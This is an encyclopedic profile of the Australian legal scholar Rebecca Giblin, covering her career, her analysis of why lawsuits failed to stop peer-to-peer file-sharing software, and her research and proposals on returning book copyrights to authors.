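# Rebecca Giblin: career and work on copyright and creators' rights

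## Education, academic posts and present role

Rebecca Giblin is an Australian legal scholar who studies copyright and its effects on the people who make, publish, lend and read creative work. She is a professor at Melbourne Law School and directs the Intellectual Property Research Institute of Australia (IPRIA), both at the University of Melbourne. General readers are most likely to know her for *Chokepoint Capitalism* (2022), a book about the power of large companies over artists and writers, which she wrote with the novelist and activist Cory Doctorow. Copyright lawyers may know her better for *Code Wars* (2011), a history of the lawsuits against file-sharing software, or for a long series of studies on how authors could get their rights back from publishers.

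Like other legal scholars, Giblin works mostly from statutes and judgments, but many of her studies also use data on subjects such as the terms in old publishing contracts or the prices of library ebooks. For this work, she leads teams with expertise in law, data science, cultural economics, literary sociology and information research, according to Melbourne Law School's *Professor Rebecca Giblin*.

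### Who holds the rights in a book

The author of a book is generally the first owner of its copyright. Few authors can print, distribute and sell a book on their own, so they hand rights to a publisher by contract, through either an assignment or an exclusive licence. An assignment transfers the copyright itself to the publisher, and what the author earns from the book afterwards depends on the contract's terms. Under an exclusive licence, the author keeps the copyright but gives the publisher sole permission to use the work. While the licence lasts, even the author may not use the work in the ways it covers. The two arrangements differ less in practice when the licence lasts as long as the copyright, because the author then owns something that only the publisher can exploit.

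In *#NotAll Publishers*, Giblin (2018) told a gathering of publishing researchers that publishers in Australia have tended to take rights for the full term of copyright, which is the author's life plus 70 years. An author who signs such a contract at 35 and dies at 85 has committed the book for 120 years. Giblin asked whether publishers could still justify taking rights for a century or more now that digital publishing has changed the economics of keeping a book available.

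Most books stop selling long before then. Once a publisher loses interest in a book, the author may be unable to offer it to anyone else unless the rights return under the contract or a statute. Lawyers call this "reversion". Since the late 2010s, Giblin has worked on when it should happen and whether authors can rely on contracts to secure it.

### From technology consulting to Monash

Giblin began her career as a technology consultant inside businesses in the UK and Australia, according to her profile at The Conversation, a website where academics write for the general public. She then took a law degree with first-class honours and worked as a lawyer in public and private practice before returning to university for a doctorate. Her bachelor's degree, graduate certificate and PhD are all from Monash University in Melbourne, according to the University of Melbourne's *Prof Rebecca Giblin*.

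Giblin received her PhD from Monash in 2008. Her doctoral research was on secondary liability, the legal responsibility for copyright infringement that someone else commits. This was a current concern for the makers of peer-to-peer (P2P) software, which lets users copy files directly from one another's computers. She continued to study the subject in *Code Wars*, which offers an explanation of why a decade of mostly successful lawsuits did not reduce the supply of such programs. The book follows programmers' design choices from one court decision to the next, so her background in technology was clearly useful.

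By November 2011 Giblin was on the law faculty at Monash, according to *Rebecca Giblin*, her biography on the technology news site iTnews. Her research plans at the time were fairly scattered. The Conversation lists work on how Australian law should protect databases and other compilations of facts, and on law reform for "jailbreaking", the removal of a manufacturer's software restrictions from a device. It also lists a plan that outlasted both, which was to rewrite copyright to favour authors over owners. In 2011 she presented this as a way to combat large-scale infringement. Six years later she presented much the same idea as a way to pay authors and recover lost books, and no longer used infringement to argue for it.

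She held four visiting posts during these years. In 2011 she was a visiting scholar in international intellectual property at Columbia Law School's Kernochan Center in New York, and in 2013 she was a senior visiting scholar at the University of California, Berkeley. Appointments in Strasbourg (2015) and at Sciences Po in Paris (2018) followed. Her links with Berkeley and Columbia continued. Melbourne Law School still lists her as affiliated faculty of the Berkeley Center for Law and Technology, and a Columbia journal published her main proposal for reforming authors' rights in 2018. She is also a fellow of CREATe, a British research centre on copyright and the creative economy.

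By 2017 Giblin was an associate professor and had begun working regularly with Kimberlee Weatherall, a professor of law at the University of Sydney who specialises in intellectual property and the regulation of technology. The two edited *What if we could reimagine copyright?* (2017), a collection on how copyright might look if lawmakers could start again. They also collaborated on a study of ebook lending in public libraries under an ARC Linkage grant, which pays for university research with outside partners. Giblin was the lead investigator. According to Melbourne Law School's *Research Projects*, the other investigators were Julian Thomas of RMIT University and François Petitjean of Monash, and eight library partners took part. A library can generally lend a printed book it owns without permission, but it needs the copyright holder's permission to lend an ebook, so publishers can set the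 terms.

### The Future Fellowship and the move to Melbourne

Giblin's longest award is a Future Fellowship (FT170100011) from the Australian Research Council (ARC), a government agency that funds university research. The ARC gives these fellowships by competition to mid-career academics. Her project was formally titled "Reclaiming copyright's lost cultural value for authors and the public", though she and her team usually called it the Author's Interest Project.

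Giblin introduced the project at a Cambridge seminar, *'Orthogonalising' Copyright*, in November 2017, a few weeks before it officially began on 1 January 2018. On the project's blog, she wrote that authors are at the centre of every public argument about copyright and asked, "why does so little of copyright's rewards actually end up in their pockets?" Her answer was that the law protects whoever owns a work, and that authors often have to sign away much or all of their ownership to reach an audience. *ARC funding for project exploring authorship and copyright*, a Books+Publishing news report on the award, describes two planned studies, one of the contracts used in the Australian book trade and one of foreign laws that protect authors. Giblin also used the blog to approach authors and agents.

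Monash University's *Reclaiming copyright's lost cultural value for authors and the public* describes copyright as "non-zero-sum", meaning that a different division of rights could leave more value to share. The plan rested on this economic claim. For example, while a publisher holds the rights to an out-of-print book and does nothing with them, nobody earns anything and nobody can buy a new copy. If the rights go back to an author who finds a new outlet, the author, the outlet and the readers all gain, and the old publisher gives up little. The fellowship set out to collect evidence on how often this happens, and to find reforms that fit within the international copyright treaties, since there is no realistic prospect of amending them.

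Much of the fellowship's support went to other people's research time. Joshua Yuvaraj wrote a doctoral thesis on reversion with money from the fellowship, a government scholarship and Monash, and in 2021 won a medal for the best law thesis at Monash. He went on to the University of Auckland and became Giblin's most frequent co-author on the subject. A second doctoral student, Daniel Gilbert, studied the payments some countries make to authors when libraries lend their books, and how Australia should extend them to ebooks. Ula Furgal of the University of Glasgow was also on the team.

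Melbourne Law School's *The Author's Interest Project* lists what they produced:

- an article by Giblin setting out the reform proposal (2018)
- a history, with Yuvaraj, of a reversion right that Britain created for its empire in 1911 and that the UK, Australia and New Zealand later abolished (2019)
- a study, also with Yuvaraj, of 145 Australian publishing contracts (2021)
- datasets, from a team of four, on authors' use of the American system for ending copyright transfers (2022)
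- a book with Yuvaraj, *Copyright Reversion*, which Cambridge University Press scheduled for October 2025.

*Chokepoint Capitalism* is also on the list, which is a little surprising for a trade book about corporate power, though it also deals with creators' pay. The team also presented the case for reversion at the World Intellectual Property Organization and the World Trade Organization.

Giblin began the fellowship at Monash and finished it at Melbourne, having moved between mid-2019 and 2021. The Australian Research Council (2019) still described her as an associate professor at Monash on 1 July 2019. Monash University lists the project as finished there on 4 November 2019, which is most likely when the grant was transferred to Melbourne, since the research continued for years afterwards. She was certainly at Melbourne before Yuvaraj completed his thesis in 2021, because Melbourne Law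 School listed her as a professor while he was still a student.

Her appointment as director of IPRIA is harder to date. *Associate Professor Rebecca Giblin*, a contributor page in the University of Melbourne's research magazine, Pursuit, gives both titles, so at some point she was director while an associate professor. If the Law School was using "professor" to mean full professor by 2021, she was already director by that year.

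### IPRIA

IPRIA began in March 2002 as an initiative of IP Australia, the government agency that registers patents, trade marks and designs. The agency has given it significant funding. The University of Melbourne's Law School, Business School and Faculty of Business and Economics form its core. According to IPRIA's *Intellectual Property Research Institute of Australia*, the founders wanted Australian organisations and individuals to understand intellectual property better, use it more, and treat it as a strategic matter, because they had tended to see it as a technical one. The institute is also meant to support policy-making and inform public debate.

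Its first director was the legal scholar Andrew Christie, from 2002 to 2008. Beth Webster followed, from 2008 to 2014. Megan Richardson of the Law School and Kwanghui Lim of the Business School ran the institute jointly in 2015 and 2016, and Richardson became sole director in 2017.

The director heads a small office at the Law School. IPRIA's staff list shows Giblin with two deputy directors, one of whom, Ben Hopper, works on patent law and China. Associates from the three core faculties and from outside the university do much of the research. Giblin also sits on the advisory board, which IPRIA lists as chaired by Julie Dodds-Streeton, a former Federal Court judge. The board's other members include the copyright scholar Sam Ricketson and the head of intellectual property at Treasury Wine Estates.

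Giblin's own research has visibly shaped IPRIA, the small institute she directs. The older projects that Melbourne Law School lists are mostly about industrial property and business, including the efficiency of the global patent system, a worldwide database of trade marks, the market for design, and disputes over Australian domain names. The funded projects under Giblin's name concern books: the ebook lending study, the Author's Interest Project and Untapped, a scheme to digitise important out-of-print Australian titles and license them to libraries. IPRIA published the results of Untapped in October 2024, in a report that Melbourne Law School credits to Paul Crosby, Tessa Barrington, Airlie Lawson and Giblin. This work differs somewhat from IPRIA's founding brief of helping organisations exploit intellectual property, although that brief has always covered individuals who own intellectual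 property, as authors do.

The programme still covers patents, partly through *IP Provocations*, a podcast in which hosts Giblin and Weatherall ask guests broad and sometimes contentious questions about the patent system. IP Australia, which runs that system, supported the series. According to IPRIA's *IP Provocations*, the makers nevertheless had full academic freedom in designing the conversations, and the views are those of the individual speakers. The law schools at Melbourne and Sydney gave additional support.

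### Present role

As of June 2026, Giblin was a professor at Melbourne Law School and director of IPRIA. Both institutions still listed her as an "ARC Future Fellow", although the Law School dates the fellowship project from 2018 to 2025.

She taught in the Melbourne Law Masters, the school's postgraduate programme, in 2025. She is a member of the intellectual property committee of the Law Council of Australia, which represents the country's legal profession, and of the editorial board of the Copyright Evidence Project. Her current research includes work on whether generative AI strengthens the case for rights that belong to people as human beings, separate from anything owed to machines or corporations. Almost all of her research is free to read online.

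## Why lawsuits did not stop file-sharing software

From 1999, record and film companies sued the makers of one file-sharing program after another, and they won every major case. Napster, Aimster, Grokster, Morpheus and Kazaa all effectively left the market. Yet by 2007 users had more P2P programs to choose from than ever. Giblin wrote her doctoral thesis on these cases, then tried to explain the outcome in *Code Wars* (2011) and in *Physical World Assumptions and Software World Realities* (2012), an article she drew from the book while visiting Columbia.

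Giblin argues that judges had developed the relevant law in disputes over physical places and machines, whose characteristics software often did not share. Developers first used these differences to escape liability. After the US Supreme Court found another way to hold them liable, most of the people who replaced them were hardly worth suing.

### Knowledge and control

Secondary liability is responsibility for someone else's infringement. It is useful to copyright owners when there are too many direct infringers to sue, because one judgment against an intermediary can stop a great deal of copying. Before Napster, US courts recognised two forms. Contributory liability applied to anyone who knew of an infringement and induced, caused or materially contributed to it. Vicarious liability applied to anyone who had the right and ability to supervise the infringer and a direct financial interest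 in the infringement, even if they did not know about it.

The Supreme Court also created an important exception in 1984, in a case about Sony's Betamax video recorder. Selling copying equipment was not contributory infringement if the equipment was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses".

Giblin argues that these tests worked well when applied to the defendants of the time. A market organiser who rents a stall to a seller of bootleg records can hardly avoid knowing about the records, and can always throw the seller out. Giving up that control would make the organiser's business much less efficient or profitable. Knowledge and control were therefore fairly reliable signs that an intermediary was to blame.

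Shawn Fanning released the first version of Napster on 1 June 1999, while still a teenager. Users kept the music on their own computers, but Napster's servers held a live index of who had which songs. In 2001 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, found that Napster was likely to be liable on two grounds. The company knew about infringing files and supplied the "site and facilities" for copying them, and it could have searched its index and blocked the users responsible. Napster switched off its servers on 1 July 2001.

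The court had treated a product more leniently than a continuing service, so other developers might be safe if they released a program and then had nothing more to do with it. The legal scholar Randal Picker called the decision a "roadmap" to avoiding liability by staying out of the centre of the network and giving up any ability to police it.

### Designing out liability

John Deep created Aimster, which worked much like Napster but encrypted everything users sent each other, so that he could say he had no way of knowing what they shared. Another appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, rejected this argument in 2003 and treated the encryption as wilful blindness. It also held that even a service with substantial lawful uses would have to show that reducing infringement would have been disproportionately costly.

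Other developers removed central control from their software. Two programmers wrote Gnutella, which had no central server, in fourteen days. Every user's computer had to help carry the network's traffic, which grew with the number of users until the network collapsed for more than a month. The entrepreneurs Niklas Zennström and Janus Friis then commissioned a compromise called FastTrack. It automatically turned users' computers that were powerful and had fast connections into "supernodes", which did the work of Napster's servers without the company having to run any. FastTrack powered Kazaa, and the two men's company also licensed it to the companies behind Grokster and Morpheus. Users downloaded Kazaa alone an estimated 317 million times in under four years.

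For a while this design succeeded in court. A trial judge in 2003 and the Ninth Circuit in 2004 both found for the makers of Grokster and Morpheus (which had by then switched to Gnutella). The companies kept no index and could not suspend anyone's account. If they learned of an infringement, they could do nothing to stop it, so their knowledge did not make them liable. Giblin criticises the appeals court for not asking why the companies lacked control, since they had almost certainly arranged this to avoid liability. The decision encouraged designs that nobody could police, even where a safer design would have cost very little.

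The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision in 2005 on a new ground taken from patent law. Under "inducement", anyone who distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the infringements that result. As evidence of intent, the Court noted that the companies had courted former Napster users, had not tried to filter out infringing files, and earned more from advertising the more people used the software. Grokster's owner settled within months, and a court entered judgment against the maker of Morpheus in September 2006.

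The Court left in place the Ninth Circuit's findings on material contribution and supervision. On Giblin's reading, the developers had therefore designed their software in a way that avoided both older forms of liability, but lost because of how they had behaved. Someone who copied the design without the incriminating marketing would face much less legal risk.

### Four assumptions about the physical world

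Giblin identifies four assumptions behind the older law, and argues that each can fail for software:

1. "Everybody is bound by physical world rules." In the physical cases, a person who helped others to infringe on a large scale would usually know about it and have some control over it. A programmer can design the knowledge and the control away.

2. "Developing and distributing distribution products is expensive." Few companies can afford to make printing presses or video recorders, and those that can are easy to find and worth suing. In 2004 the computer scientist Edward Felten published a working P2P program of just fifteen lines, to show how hard such software would be to regulate. At least one challenger then got it down to six. Sites such as SourceForge, a repository for openly published software, would distribute a program free of charge.

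3. "Distribution technologies are developed for profit." A company that has invested heavily needs a return, and the risk of a lawsuit makes it cautious. A hobbyist may be content with the puzzle or the reputation. SourceForge hosted P2P projects that had been going for years with no apparent source of revenue.

4. "Rational developers of distribution technologies will not share their secrets", whether with customers or with rivals. Many programmers do publish their source code, the human-readable instructions behind a program, and let anyone adapt it. Others can then carry on if the original developer stops.

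Giblin overstates the case against the first assumption when she writes that no physical law applies in the virtual context. Gnutella broke down because its users' connections had limited capacity. But her argument depends only on the narrower claim that a software developer can give up knowledge and control much more easily than a market organiser can, which the cases support.

The other three assumptions explain why inducement did not solve the problem. A business produces marketing plans, internal documents and advertising revenue, but a volunteer may have none of them. In *How litigation only spurred on P2P file sharing*, for iTnews, Giblin argued that the new doctrine removed Kazaa and similar companies, but that "an enormous number of programmers" then wrote programs without the features that had made those companies liable.

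### BitTorrent and the end of the campaign

Giblin's main example is BitTorrent, which the programmer Bram Cohen released in 2002 to help music fans exchange very large, lawful concert recordings. A user splits a file into pieces and publishes a small "torrent" file that describes them. Other users' programs read the torrent file, find one another, and swap pieces until each has the whole file. Everyone uploads while downloading, so a file spreads faster as more people want it. At first the programs needed a server called a tracker to find one another, but Cohen's company did not need to run the trackers or the websites that listed torrents. Later versions could work without trackers.

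BitTorrent was fast and, in Giblin's analysis, immune from contributory and vicarious liability. This contradicted the legal scholar Tim Wu, who had compared P2P programmers to tax lawyers looking for loopholes and argued in 2003 that they gained legal safety by accepting slower and less stable networks. A claim that BitTorrent's creator, Bram Cohen, had induced infringement was at least arguable. Cohen had consistently promoted lawful uses, which counted in his favour. But FurthurNet, an earlier program for the same community of live-music fans, restricted sharing to music by artists who had agreed to it, and Cohen had not built in any such filter. Yet when Giblin wrote, nobody had sued a provider of BitTorrent software over its users' infringements.

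Giblin thinks copyright owners had realised that winning a case against Cohen would achieve nothing. Kazaa's owners kept their source code secret, so nobody else could take over its development when they settled in July 2006. Cohen, however, had published BitTorrent's code. SourceForge typically listed well over a hundred BitTorrent programs, and a judgment about one developer's bad conduct would not have affected the others. Wu had already pointed out that P2P software let ordinary people distribute copies, which only a few companies could do before. Giblin adds that the ability to make the software had spread too.

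Giblin probably overstates the contrast with Kazaa. She cites a German survey from late 2006 that put the share of P2P activity there on FastTrack, Kazaa's network, at 0.06%, and she attributes this to the settlement. That is a very fast collapse for software already installed on millions of computers. She also writes that other technologies had overtaken Kazaa's before it closed, so the settlement may have ended a network that people were already leaving.

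### How much the numbers show

Giblin's evidence for the growth in programs comes from her own searches of SourceForge, where she found 2,180 file-sharing projects on 24 October 2007 and 3,502 on 23 December 2008, a rise of 61% in fourteen months. She acknowledges that there are no reliable statistics going back to Napster. Both counts were made more than two years after the Supreme Court's decision, so they cannot show whether the decision sped up growth. Some of the projects may also have been unfinished or had hardly any users.

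This evidence does not fully support her strongest causal claim, that the growth can be traced directly to the Court's failure to understand software. Gnutella and BitTorrent both appeared before the 2005 ruling. If P2P programs are as cheap and enjoyable to write as she says, people would probably have kept writing them whatever the Court decided. A safer conclusion is that the ruling did not stop the growth.

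The number of programs does not measure the amount of infringement, because one popular program can account for more copying than a thousand obscure ones. Giblin also gives some figures on use. The measurement company BigChampagne estimated that 9.35 million people were sharing files at any one time in 2007, and other estimates put P2P at up to 90% of internet traffic. The traffic figure is a poor guide to the number of works copied, because films are much larger files than songs. She also cites an Australian study of 1,000 torrents that classed 89% as definitely infringing and 0.3% as definitely not, and notes that critics have questioned its methods. These figures show that file sharing was still enormous after the lawsuits, but not how much larger it would have been without them.

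Giblin does not dispute that the lawsuits closed the big commercial operators. A description of the book in the P2P Foundation's *Book of the Day* refers to a "massive shakeout" of these companies. But she argues that Kazaa and LimeWire closed only after their owners had taken most of the profits, and that non-commercial programs could facilitate infringement just as well. Her argument reasonably explains why the software survived, but it is less helpful for understanding the companies that never entered the market because they feared a lawsuit, a deterrent she had taken very seriously in her earlier work on Australian law.

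### Why Kazaa lost in Australia

In her 2009 article *The Uncertainties, Baby*, Giblin compares Australian law with British and Canadian law. Courts in all three countries ask whether a defendant "authorised" someone else's infringement, but they interpret the word differently. In Britain it means granting, or claiming to grant, the right to copy. The House of Lords therefore cleared the electronics company Amstrad in 1988, although the company had advertised its double cassette decks in a way likely to encourage home copying. Australian and Canadian courts both define "authorise" as "sanction, approve or countenance", which sounds much wider. Canada's Supreme Court has read the phrase narrowly, and in 2004 it rejected the Australian approach as too favourable to copyright owners.

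The Australian approach goes back to 1975, when the High Court held a university liable because someone had copied a Frank Moorhouse story on a library photocopier. Since 2000, the Copyright Act has required courts to consider the defendant's power to prevent the infringement, its relationship with the infringer, and any reasonable steps it took. Australia has no equivalent of the Betamax exception. Giblin titles one chapter of *Code Wars* "Goldilocks and the Three Laws", explaining in the subtitle that rights holders would never have sued a P2P provider under British or Canadian law, and that Australian law was "just right".

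Record companies sued Kazaa's operator, Sharman Networks, in Australia's Federal Court and won in 2005. Justice Wilcox found that Sharman profited from file sharing, knew its users were likely to be sharing copyright material, and had encouraged them with a campaign called "Join the Revolution". Sharman argued that it could not be liable unless it had control over its users. Wilcox found that it could have restricted them, for example by filtering keywords, so he did not need to decide whether the law required control.

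Giblin thought that somebody should decide whether a defendant with no power to prevent infringement can be liable for it under Australian law. Older Australian cases treated that power as essential, but the Act refers to the extent "(if any)" of the power, which implies that a defendant might be liable without it. If the power is essential, developers have the same incentive as they had in America to design software they cannot control. If it is not, the maker of a useful product may not know in advance whether releasing it is lawful. She argued that this uncertainty favours established companies, because it discourages the newcomers most likely to disrupt their business.

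### What the law might do instead

In the Columbia article, Giblin suggests that courts should openly recognise how software differs from physical technology and consider separate standards for the two. She is fairly sympathetic to the cost test from the Aimster case. One objection to that test was that a similar one could have forced Sony to remove the fast-forward button from its video recorders. This objection would be much weaker if the test applied only to software.

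Giblin develops a fuller proposal in the book. Karapapa (2012) writes in *Code Wars reviewed* that she builds on work by Peter Menell and David Nimmer to extend the idea of a "reasonable alternative design" to P2P software. In product liability law, this is a less harmful design that the maker could reasonably have chosen. Karapapa, a copyright lecturer, found the proposal promising and feasible.

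A ruling about a design has a clear advantage over one about inducement, because it would be relevant to every program that shared the design, however well the programmer had behaved. But copyright owners would still have to find and sue large numbers of volunteers, and anyone with the source code could remove a required filter. Jeremy Phillips, in a review quoted by the publisher of *Code Wars*, took Giblin's conclusion to be that there is no "panacea" for this kind of infringement, though there is still room to handle it better.

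Copyright owners had meanwhile turned to suing internet service providers. On 25 March 2026 the US Supreme Court unanimously held that one provider, Cox Communications, was not liable for its users' file sharing, and rejected a $1 billion jury verdict. Ochoa (2026) notes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that seven justices also seem to have abandoned the rule that knowing about infringement and materially contributing to it is enough for contributory liability. If lower courts read the decision that way, US developers will no longer need to design around that rule.

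## Returning copyright to creators: the proposal and the evidence

In *What if we could reimagine copyright?* (2017), Giblin and Weatherall imagined a copyright system designed without regard to existing law, vested interests or international treaties. They concluded that it would do much more to protect authors, rely less on chance to keep works available, and attach obligations to the rights it granted. They accepted that no country could adopt such a system in full. The Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, requires most works to be protected for at least the author's life plus 50 years, and any of its more than 170 members can veto a change. TRIPS, a World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement, makes Berne's rules enforceable.

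In *A New Copyright Bargain?*, Giblin (2018) proposed that authors should be able to transfer or exclusively license their rights for no more than 25 years, after which the rights would return to them automatically. She reached this figure by separating three aims of copyright: getting works made, keeping them available, and rewarding their authors.

### Why 25 years

A publisher decides whether to invest in a book by estimating what it will earn, and income in the distant future adds little to that estimate. At a real interest rate of 7%, a dollar due in 80 years is worth less than half a cent today. Most works also stop earning long before then. Giblin cites estimates that sales of fiction become negligible within a year, and that works published in 1962 had an average commercial life of 18.5 years. When US owners had to renew their copyrights to keep them, they renewed only 13% of those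 registered between 1923 and 1942. Giblin concludes that the prospect of income after year 25 does little or nothing to encourage investment.

Giblin's argument depends on most books having stopped selling within 25 years. Interest rates alone do not support it, because at 7%, a dollar due in 25 years is still worth about 18 cents today. The argument is weaker for the few books that sell for decades.

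Lawmakers have also defended long terms as a way to keep owners investing in old works. In Giblin's view, the best evidence for this comes from the United States before 1920, when publishers hesitated to pay for typesetting foreign books because they could not get exclusive rights to them. More recent research suggests the opposite. The legal scholar Paul Heald compared bestsellers from 1913 to 1932 and found that by 2006, 98% of those in the public domain, where anyone may publish them, were in print, against 74% of those still in copyright.

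Giblin's team ran its own test across four countries in *What happens when books enter the public domain?* They used the Oxford Companions to five national literatures to identify important authors who died between 1962 and 1967. These authors' books were out of copyright in New Zealand and Canada but still in copyright in Australia. In the United States, their status depended on whether the owner had renewed the copyright. None of the books had originally been digital, so an ebook edition indicated that someone had invested in making one. After controlling for other factors, the team found that commercial publishers digitised these books and licensed them to libraries at substantially higher rates where copyright had expired.

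This is good evidence that copyright owners neglect old books, but weaker evidence for reversion. Any publisher can issue a book in the public domain, whereas a reverted book still has a single owner, and an author or heir can neglect it just as a publisher can.

If neither investment nor availability justifies the later years of copyright, they are mainly a reward for authors. Giblin argues that publishers collect much of this reward, and that their interests differ from authors' as a book ages. Her example is library ebook licences for 14 books that won the Pulitzer Prize for fiction. In 2017 an Australian library could license John Updike's *Rabbit at Rest* for US$22, twice the paperback price, and would lose it after two years or 36 loans. Giblin suggests that such prices make sense for a publisher trying to maximise its overall share of library budgets, even if some authors earn less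 and fewer people read their books. Fourteen books are too few to establish a general pattern, but her e-lending project later extended the work to almost 100,000.

### Fitting reform within the treaties

Berne and TRIPS set a minimum copyright term but have no rule about who must own the copyright. A country can therefore limit transfers to 25 years without shortening the term. Under the treaties, it cannot make copyright itself depend on registration, but it can require registration of transfers. Giblin would make unregistered transfers void, which would create a public record of ownership. Publishers could not buy the next 25 years in advance, though a publisher and creator could agree to replace a contract before it expired. A publisher might want to do this if a film adaptation came out in year 24.

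Rights could return to authors nobody can find, or to heirs who do not know they have them. Giblin's solution is an "author's domain", inspired by Victor Hugo's 1878 proposal that publishers pay to print out-of-copyright books, with most of the money supporting new writers. After 25 years, authors would confirm that they still wanted their rights, perhaps by clicking a link. If they did not, a "cultural steward" would license the work and spend the proceeds on grants, prizes and fellowships for authors. The author could reclaim the work at any time.

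A country could not impose this condition on foreign works, but Berne does not govern how it treats works first published at home. Publishers might try to avoid the condition by publishing Australian books abroad first. Giblin replies that a country could interpret Berne as letting it regulate its own nationals wherever they publish, and that only another government could challenge this, through the WTO. This interpretation is plausible, but it leaves the most original part of the scheme legally uncertain. She wrote that the model needed "significant empirical work" before anyone could responsibly advocate it.

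### What can trigger a return

How much reversion benefits an author depends heavily on what triggers it. Many contracts return the rights when a book goes out of print, but count it as in print while it is "available for sale in any edition". An ebook or print-on-demand edition can meet that test indefinitely while selling almost no copies. A clearer clause might return the rights when a book sells fewer than 50 copies in a year.

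"Use-it-or-lose-it" rights can be narrower. They might let an author reclaim audiobook or German translation rights that a publisher has not used, while the publisher keeps selling the printed book. An insolvency clause returns the rights if the publisher goes out of business. A fixed time limit applies even when the publisher is doing well, so it can help the author of a successful book negotiate a better deal.

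Suppose an Australian author signs a contract in 2020, aged 30, for the full term of copyright, and dies in 2075. The contract runs until 2145, a total of 125 years. Different time limits would produce very different results:

| Rule | Rights return in | Who receives them |
|---|---|---|
| No right of reversion | Never (copyright expires in 2145) | Nobody |
| Canadian rule: 25 years after death | 2100 | The author's heirs |
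| US rule: 35 years after transfer | 2055 | The author, aged 65, after serving notice between 2045 and 2053 |
| Giblin's proposal: 25 years after transfer | 2045 | The author, aged 55, automatically |

### What Australian contracts provide

More than half the world's countries have some statutory right of reversion, but Australia gives authors no general right of this kind, so they have to rely on their contracts. Yuvaraj and Giblin studied 145 contracts, spanning about half a century, from the archive of the Australian Society of Authors.

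In *Championing author rights*, Giblin reports that publishers took rights for at least the full copyright term in 83% of the contracts. In 19% they also took any extra years that a future extension of copyright might add. Thirty per cent of the contracts had no liquidation clause, 14% had no out-of-print clause, and only 6% returned unexploited rights. Only 6% used an objective test for when a book was out of print, although authors had been asking for one since the 1960s. The drafting was often poor. For example, some publishers took the whole copyright and then added a licence to do something the copyright already covered.

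These percentages describe one archive, not Australian publishing as a whole, and the older contracts may make current practice look worse than it is. Giblin acknowledges that most publishers have now adopted objective out-of-print tests. Still, if this simple improvement took some 50 years, authors have good reason not to depend on contracts alone. In *Are Contracts Enough?* (2021), Yuvaraj and Giblin propose minimum rights in legislation. These would let authors reclaim their rights under the triggers above, and also if a publisher failed to pay royalties or to account for them with reasonable transparency.

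### Untapped

Untapped tested what happens when authors get back the rights to their neglected books. Giblin first checked whether past winners of the Miles Franklin, Australia's most prestigious literary prize, were still available. She found that 37% were unavailable as ebooks and Australians could not buy 16% in any format. A panel of library experts then chose other culturally important books that had gone out of print. The project team helped authors, agents and heirs recover the rights and license the books again, and in December 2021 it published 161 of them as ebooks.

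In the first year, readers bought 5,923 copies and libraries made almost 16,000 loans, or about 37 sales and 99 loans per title. This was more than the team had expected. The team also sold the print rights to 148 of the books, and authors received an advance of almost $500 each. Some authors reported speaking fees, translations or negotiations over film and television rights.

The results show that readers wanted at least some of these books and help explain why the original publishers had not reissued them. Giblin and Yuvaraj accept that a publisher would have earned more from the same number of good new books. The strongest practical argument for giving the rights back is that sums too small to be worth a large company's time can still matter to an author.

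Untapped provides less evidence about automatic reversion on a national scale, because experts selected the books and researchers did much of the work of recovering the rights. Most authors would have neither advantage. The project did, however, give later authors a way to get their ebooks into libraries. Its publishing partner, Ligature Press, had previously been too small to interest the companies that supply ebooks to libraries. In *Best-Practice Principles for Copyright Reversion Mechanisms*, Yuvaraj and Giblin (2025) argue that regular reversion would encourage more businesses like Ligature.

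### The publishers' case for long contracts

Publishers have long argued that they need long contracts because they invest in many books that fail and cannot predict which will succeed. They also object to the state rewriting voluntary agreements. Both arguments came up in the 1960s, when the US Copyright Office considered returning rights automatically after 25 years. *US Termination Rights* (Yuvaraj and Giblin, 2025) recounts the negotiations, in which book publishers called the proposal "devastating". Their representative, Horace Manges, said that people of all kinds make bad bargains and the law does not give them another chance.

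Irwin Karp, answering for the Authors' League, said that publishers could already lose their rights under the law at the time if an author died before the 28th year of copyright, and that they had produced no evidence that this harmed them. He said a prudent author would want a time limit, because nobody knows what a book is worth when the contract is signed, but no author could get one when every publisher offered the same basic terms. On freedom of contract, he noted that publishers were then trying to dictate the prices at which shops sold their books.

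Publishers' licensing deals offer some support for Karp. The economist Paul Crosby and his team analysed more than 9,000 international deals and found that 62% lasted seven years or less. Foreign publishers pay for translation on top of most of the usual costs, yet they invest without a century of rights. But they may also take less risk, since they can often see how a book has sold in its home market.

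A harder objection is that publishers will pay authors less upfront for fewer years of rights. Giblin replies that the years after the 25th are worth almost nothing at the time of signing, so removing them should barely change the price. She found no data showing that US or Canadian authors are paid less because of their reversion laws. She also cites a model by the economists Michael Karas and Roland Kirstein, in which a termination right can reduce an author's financial risk. If publishers did use reversion as an excuse to cut payments, she would have the law set minimum payments.

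This reply is reasonable but not conclusive. US termination comes ten years later than Giblin's proposed limit and few authors use it, so its apparent lack of effect on advances is weak evidence of how an automatic 25-year rule would affect them. Publishers also seem to value their older books. Yuvaraj and Giblin quote the chief executive of HarperCollins describing the growing revenue from these books as "almost like an annuity", and take this as a sign that publishers are earning more than their continuing investment justifies. It is also a reason to expect some publishers to pay less for a shorter contract.

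### Why so few Americans terminate

Congress rejected automatic reversion and in 1976 created a right to terminate instead. For transfers made since 1978, creators can generally end the deal after 35 years, and they cannot sign away this right. They must serve notice between two and ten years before the termination date and record it with the Copyright Office, which charges at least US$125. Works that employees make as part of their jobs are excluded, along with some commissioned works.

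Yuvaraj, Giblin, Daniel Russo-Batterham and Genevieve Grant produced the first comprehensive figures on how often creators used the system by collecting the termination records in the Copyright Office's online catalogue from 1977 to 2020. Authors Alliance's *Quantifying Copyright Reversion* (2021) called the datasets a milestone, and said that American entertainment companies had exploited the lack of data when they opposed reversion rights in South Africa.

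The team found that the works covered by notices under the 35-year rule amounted to at most about 1.6% of the copyrights registered from 1978 to 1985. Only 840 were literary works. Francine Pascal, creator of the *Sweet Valley High* novels, accounted for 305 of these, and Stephen King and Nora Roberts were also among the authors who used the rule most.

Yuvaraj and Giblin blame the design of the law, rather than a lack of interest among authors, for how few reclaim their rights. They argue that 35 years is too long for most works and that the procedure is expensive and easy to get wrong. The comics artist Daniel DeCarlo, for example, counted 35 years from the publication of his work in 1967, but a court held that the period ran from agreements he had made in 1988 and 1996. The team also found 24 titles in the records with termination dates before 2013, the first year a termination under the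 rule could take effect.

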